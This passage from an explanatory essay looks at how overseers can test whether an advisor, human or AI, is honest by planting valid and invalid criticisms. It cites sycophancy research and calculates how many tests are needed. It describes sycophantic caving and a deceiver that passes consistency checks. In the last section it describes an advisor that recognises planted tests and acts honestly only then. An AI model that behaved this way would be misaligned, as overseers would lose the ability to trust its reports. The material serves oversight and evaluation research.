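Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers. This nearly eliminated its extra deference to the user, but the model now moved a long way towards third parties' opinions, which it had previously ignored. Its total movement towards a user's opinion therefore shrank much less. If it started at 50% with no opinion in the prompt, a user's opinion would still have moved it to about 68%, compared with 76% before the training. A developer who measured only the gap between users and third parties would have thought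 the problem was almost solved.

A deceiver can do well on both measures. An engineer who says "90% sure" whatever happens makes no revisions to predict, so the Martingale Score is zero. A deceiver who invents a consistent set of probabilities satisfies Bayes' rule. Both measures only compare an advisor's statements with one another, so they can't show whether the advisor believes them.

### Planting criticisms

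To test whether an advisor responds to good reasons, the council needs criticisms it can already judge. As in the test suggested for expert witnesses, it could give the engineer the original file of an old project where builders have since dug up the ground, then raise valid and invalid objections to the engineer's recommendation. A valid objection might be "Boring 4 shows clay down to six metres, and your foundations stop at three." An invalid one might cite boring 9 for the same complaint, although the file places that boring on a different site. An honest and competent engineer should accept the first objection and point out the mistake in the second.

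An invalid objection can test an advisor's honesty only if the advisor is able to see what is wrong with it. If the council forged a survey and the engineer had no way to detect the forgery, an honest engineer would be right to concede, because surveys are normally good evidence. Shapira and colleagues similarly judge a revision by the support available at the time, even if the new answer later turns out to be wrong.

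*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 simulated conversations, distinguishes resisting pressure from responding to evidence. In its main example, a team leader believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the leader only says "I need you to take my side", the model should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If the leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate, the model should change its view. The benchmark scores sympathy separately, so acknowledging the leader's frustration doesn't count as giving in. The council should likewise ignore phrases like "I understand your concern" and check whether the recommendation changes.

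The council should also vary who raises the objection. Whoever mentions boring 9, the file shows that it is on another site, so an engineer who corrects a councillor about it but gives way to a professor is responding to rank. However, when an objection is only an assertion, the speaker's record is legitimate evidence, and an honest advisor should give more weight to someone who has usually been right.

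An overseer has to try several kinds of pressure, because more forceful objections don't always have more effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and more aggressive ones produced more agreement. But in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that handle images as well as text, simply stating a wrong answer led to sycophantic answers 58% of the time, compared with 45% for appeals to authority and 40% for social pressure. In longer conversations, social pressure had more effect than appeals to authority.

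Small differences in wording can also distort the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark on which models had caved more when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. The early objections always named an answer, but the milder late ones didn't. Naming an answer made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to adopt what the user said. When both kinds of objection named an answer, models caved less to the early objections than to the late ones in three of five tests. Even moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the question raised caving by 19 points in one small model and lowered it by 8 in another.

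The council's valid and invalid objections should therefore have the same form, each naming a boring and a depth. The advisor should have the same space to reply each time, since Lee found that reply length affects how often models correct themselves. A fresh copy of an AI system can answer each version, as in the cross-examination of debaters, but a human engineer will remember the previous version and needs a new case each time. The overseer should also ask several times. Gupta and colleagues collected 20 replies to each version, because a model that caves in a fifth of its replies would seem never to cave if they looked only at its most likely reply.

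Before raising an objection, the council should write down which of the engineer's other claims depend on the disputed one. It should also note at least one claim that doesn't, such as the estimate of the river's flow.

| How the advisor responds to "the soil is soft" | Foundation cost | Ranking of the sites | River's flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the objection and works it through | Rises | Reconsiders it | Same as before |
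| Agrees only in words | Same as before | Same as before | Same as before |
| Gives way to everything | Rises | Abandons it | Changes if anyone questions it |

If the council uses an old project, it also knows what the foundations actually cost. It can then catch an advisor who raises the estimate just enough to look responsive, though an honest engineer may also underestimate the cost.

### How many criticisms it takes

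In the council's invented example, honest advisors concede to 80% of valid criticisms and deceivers to 30%, so each concession multiplies the odds of honesty by 2.67 and each refusal by 0.29. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. An honest advisor therefore adds on average

0.8 × ln(2.67) + 0.2 × ln(0.29) = 0.534

to the log odds with each criticism. Going from even odds to 95% means reaching odds of 19 to 1, and ln(19) is 2.944. Dividing 2.944 by 0.534 gives 5.5, so it takes about six independent valid criticisms.

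Individual results vary a lot around that average.

| Concessions out of six | Probability of honesty | How often an honest advisor gets this result | How often a deceiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.7% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 39% | 1% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 31% | 8% | 19% |
| 2 or fewer | Below 5% | 2% | 74% |

An honest advisor passes 95% only about two times in three. The council would need 13 criticisms to raise that to 90%.

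The council also needs to test the advisor with invalid criticisms, because an advisor that agrees with everyone would concede to all six valid ones and look 99.7% likely to be honest. In this example, honest advisors and deceivers both concede to 20% of invalid criticisms, so these criticisms can't distinguish the two, but they can expose an advisor that always agrees. If the advisor concedes to all six invalid criticisms as well, it fits neither description, and the council should discard the 99.7% estimate.

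The calculation also assumes that each response is independent evidence. If all six objections rest on the same survey, an engineer who accepts the survey will accept them all, so the council should count this as one concession, which justifies a probability of 73%. Similarly, putting one objection to 20 copies of an AI system shows how the system responds to that objection, but it doesn't provide 20 independent tests of honesty. Responses to objections about different matters can also be linked, since an engineer who is tired or wants to make a good impression may concede every time.

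The council would find it hard to measure how often honest and deceptive advisors actually concede, because it would need to test many advisors already known to be one or the other. Among AI systems, the known deceivers are mostly models that researchers instructed or trained to lie. A deceiver with its own aim might concede much more often than these models do.

### Criticisms the overseer can't judge

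An overseer who can't tell which criticisms are valid needs more of them, and the number grows quickly as the valid share falls. If only half are valid, honest advisors concede to 50% of all criticisms and deceivers to 25%, and the same calculation gives 21 criticisms instead of six. If one in ten is valid, the rates are 26% and 21%, and the council needs about 410, too many to raise in one meeting.

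The test is therefore weakest on the subjects where the council most needs advice. The council can use old projects where the answers are known, but an engineer may be honest about those and lie about the east bank, where the family owns land. It can hire a second engineer to sort the objections, but then it has to trust that engineer. Sometimes it can record the first engineer's responses and wait for the builders to dig. That shows whether to trust the engineer next time, but it comes too late for this wall.

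### An advisor that recognises the test

A deceptive advisor that recognises a planted criticism can respond as an honest advisor would, then go back to defending its plan when the criticism is real. It may recognise the test because the project is old, because no councillor would think of the objection, or because every question contains the same phrase.

Suppose a deceiver recognises half of the planted valid criticisms, and concedes to 80% of those and 30% of the rest, for an overall rate of 55%. Its chance of conceding to at least five out of six rises from 1% to 16%, and if it does, a council that still assumes a rate of 30% will think the deceiver is almost certainly honest. Even a council that knows the true rate needs 22 criticisms instead of six to tell the deceiver from an honest advisor, and no number is enough if the deceiver recognises every test.

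Telling the advisor that some objections will be tests doesn't ruin the method, as long as it can't tell which ones. A deceiver then risks exposure whenever it rejects a good objection. If that risk makes it concede to every good objection, the council gets better plans but learns nothing about who is honest.

The hardest test to recognise is a real criticism of the current plan. The council could have a second engineer confirm privately that the clay on the east bank is too soft, then let a councillor raise it as an ordinary worry. Neither the wording nor the subject would reveal the test, and a deceiver who wants the wall would have to give up the wall to pass. The council can't do this often, because somebody has to find and confirm a serious flaw each time.
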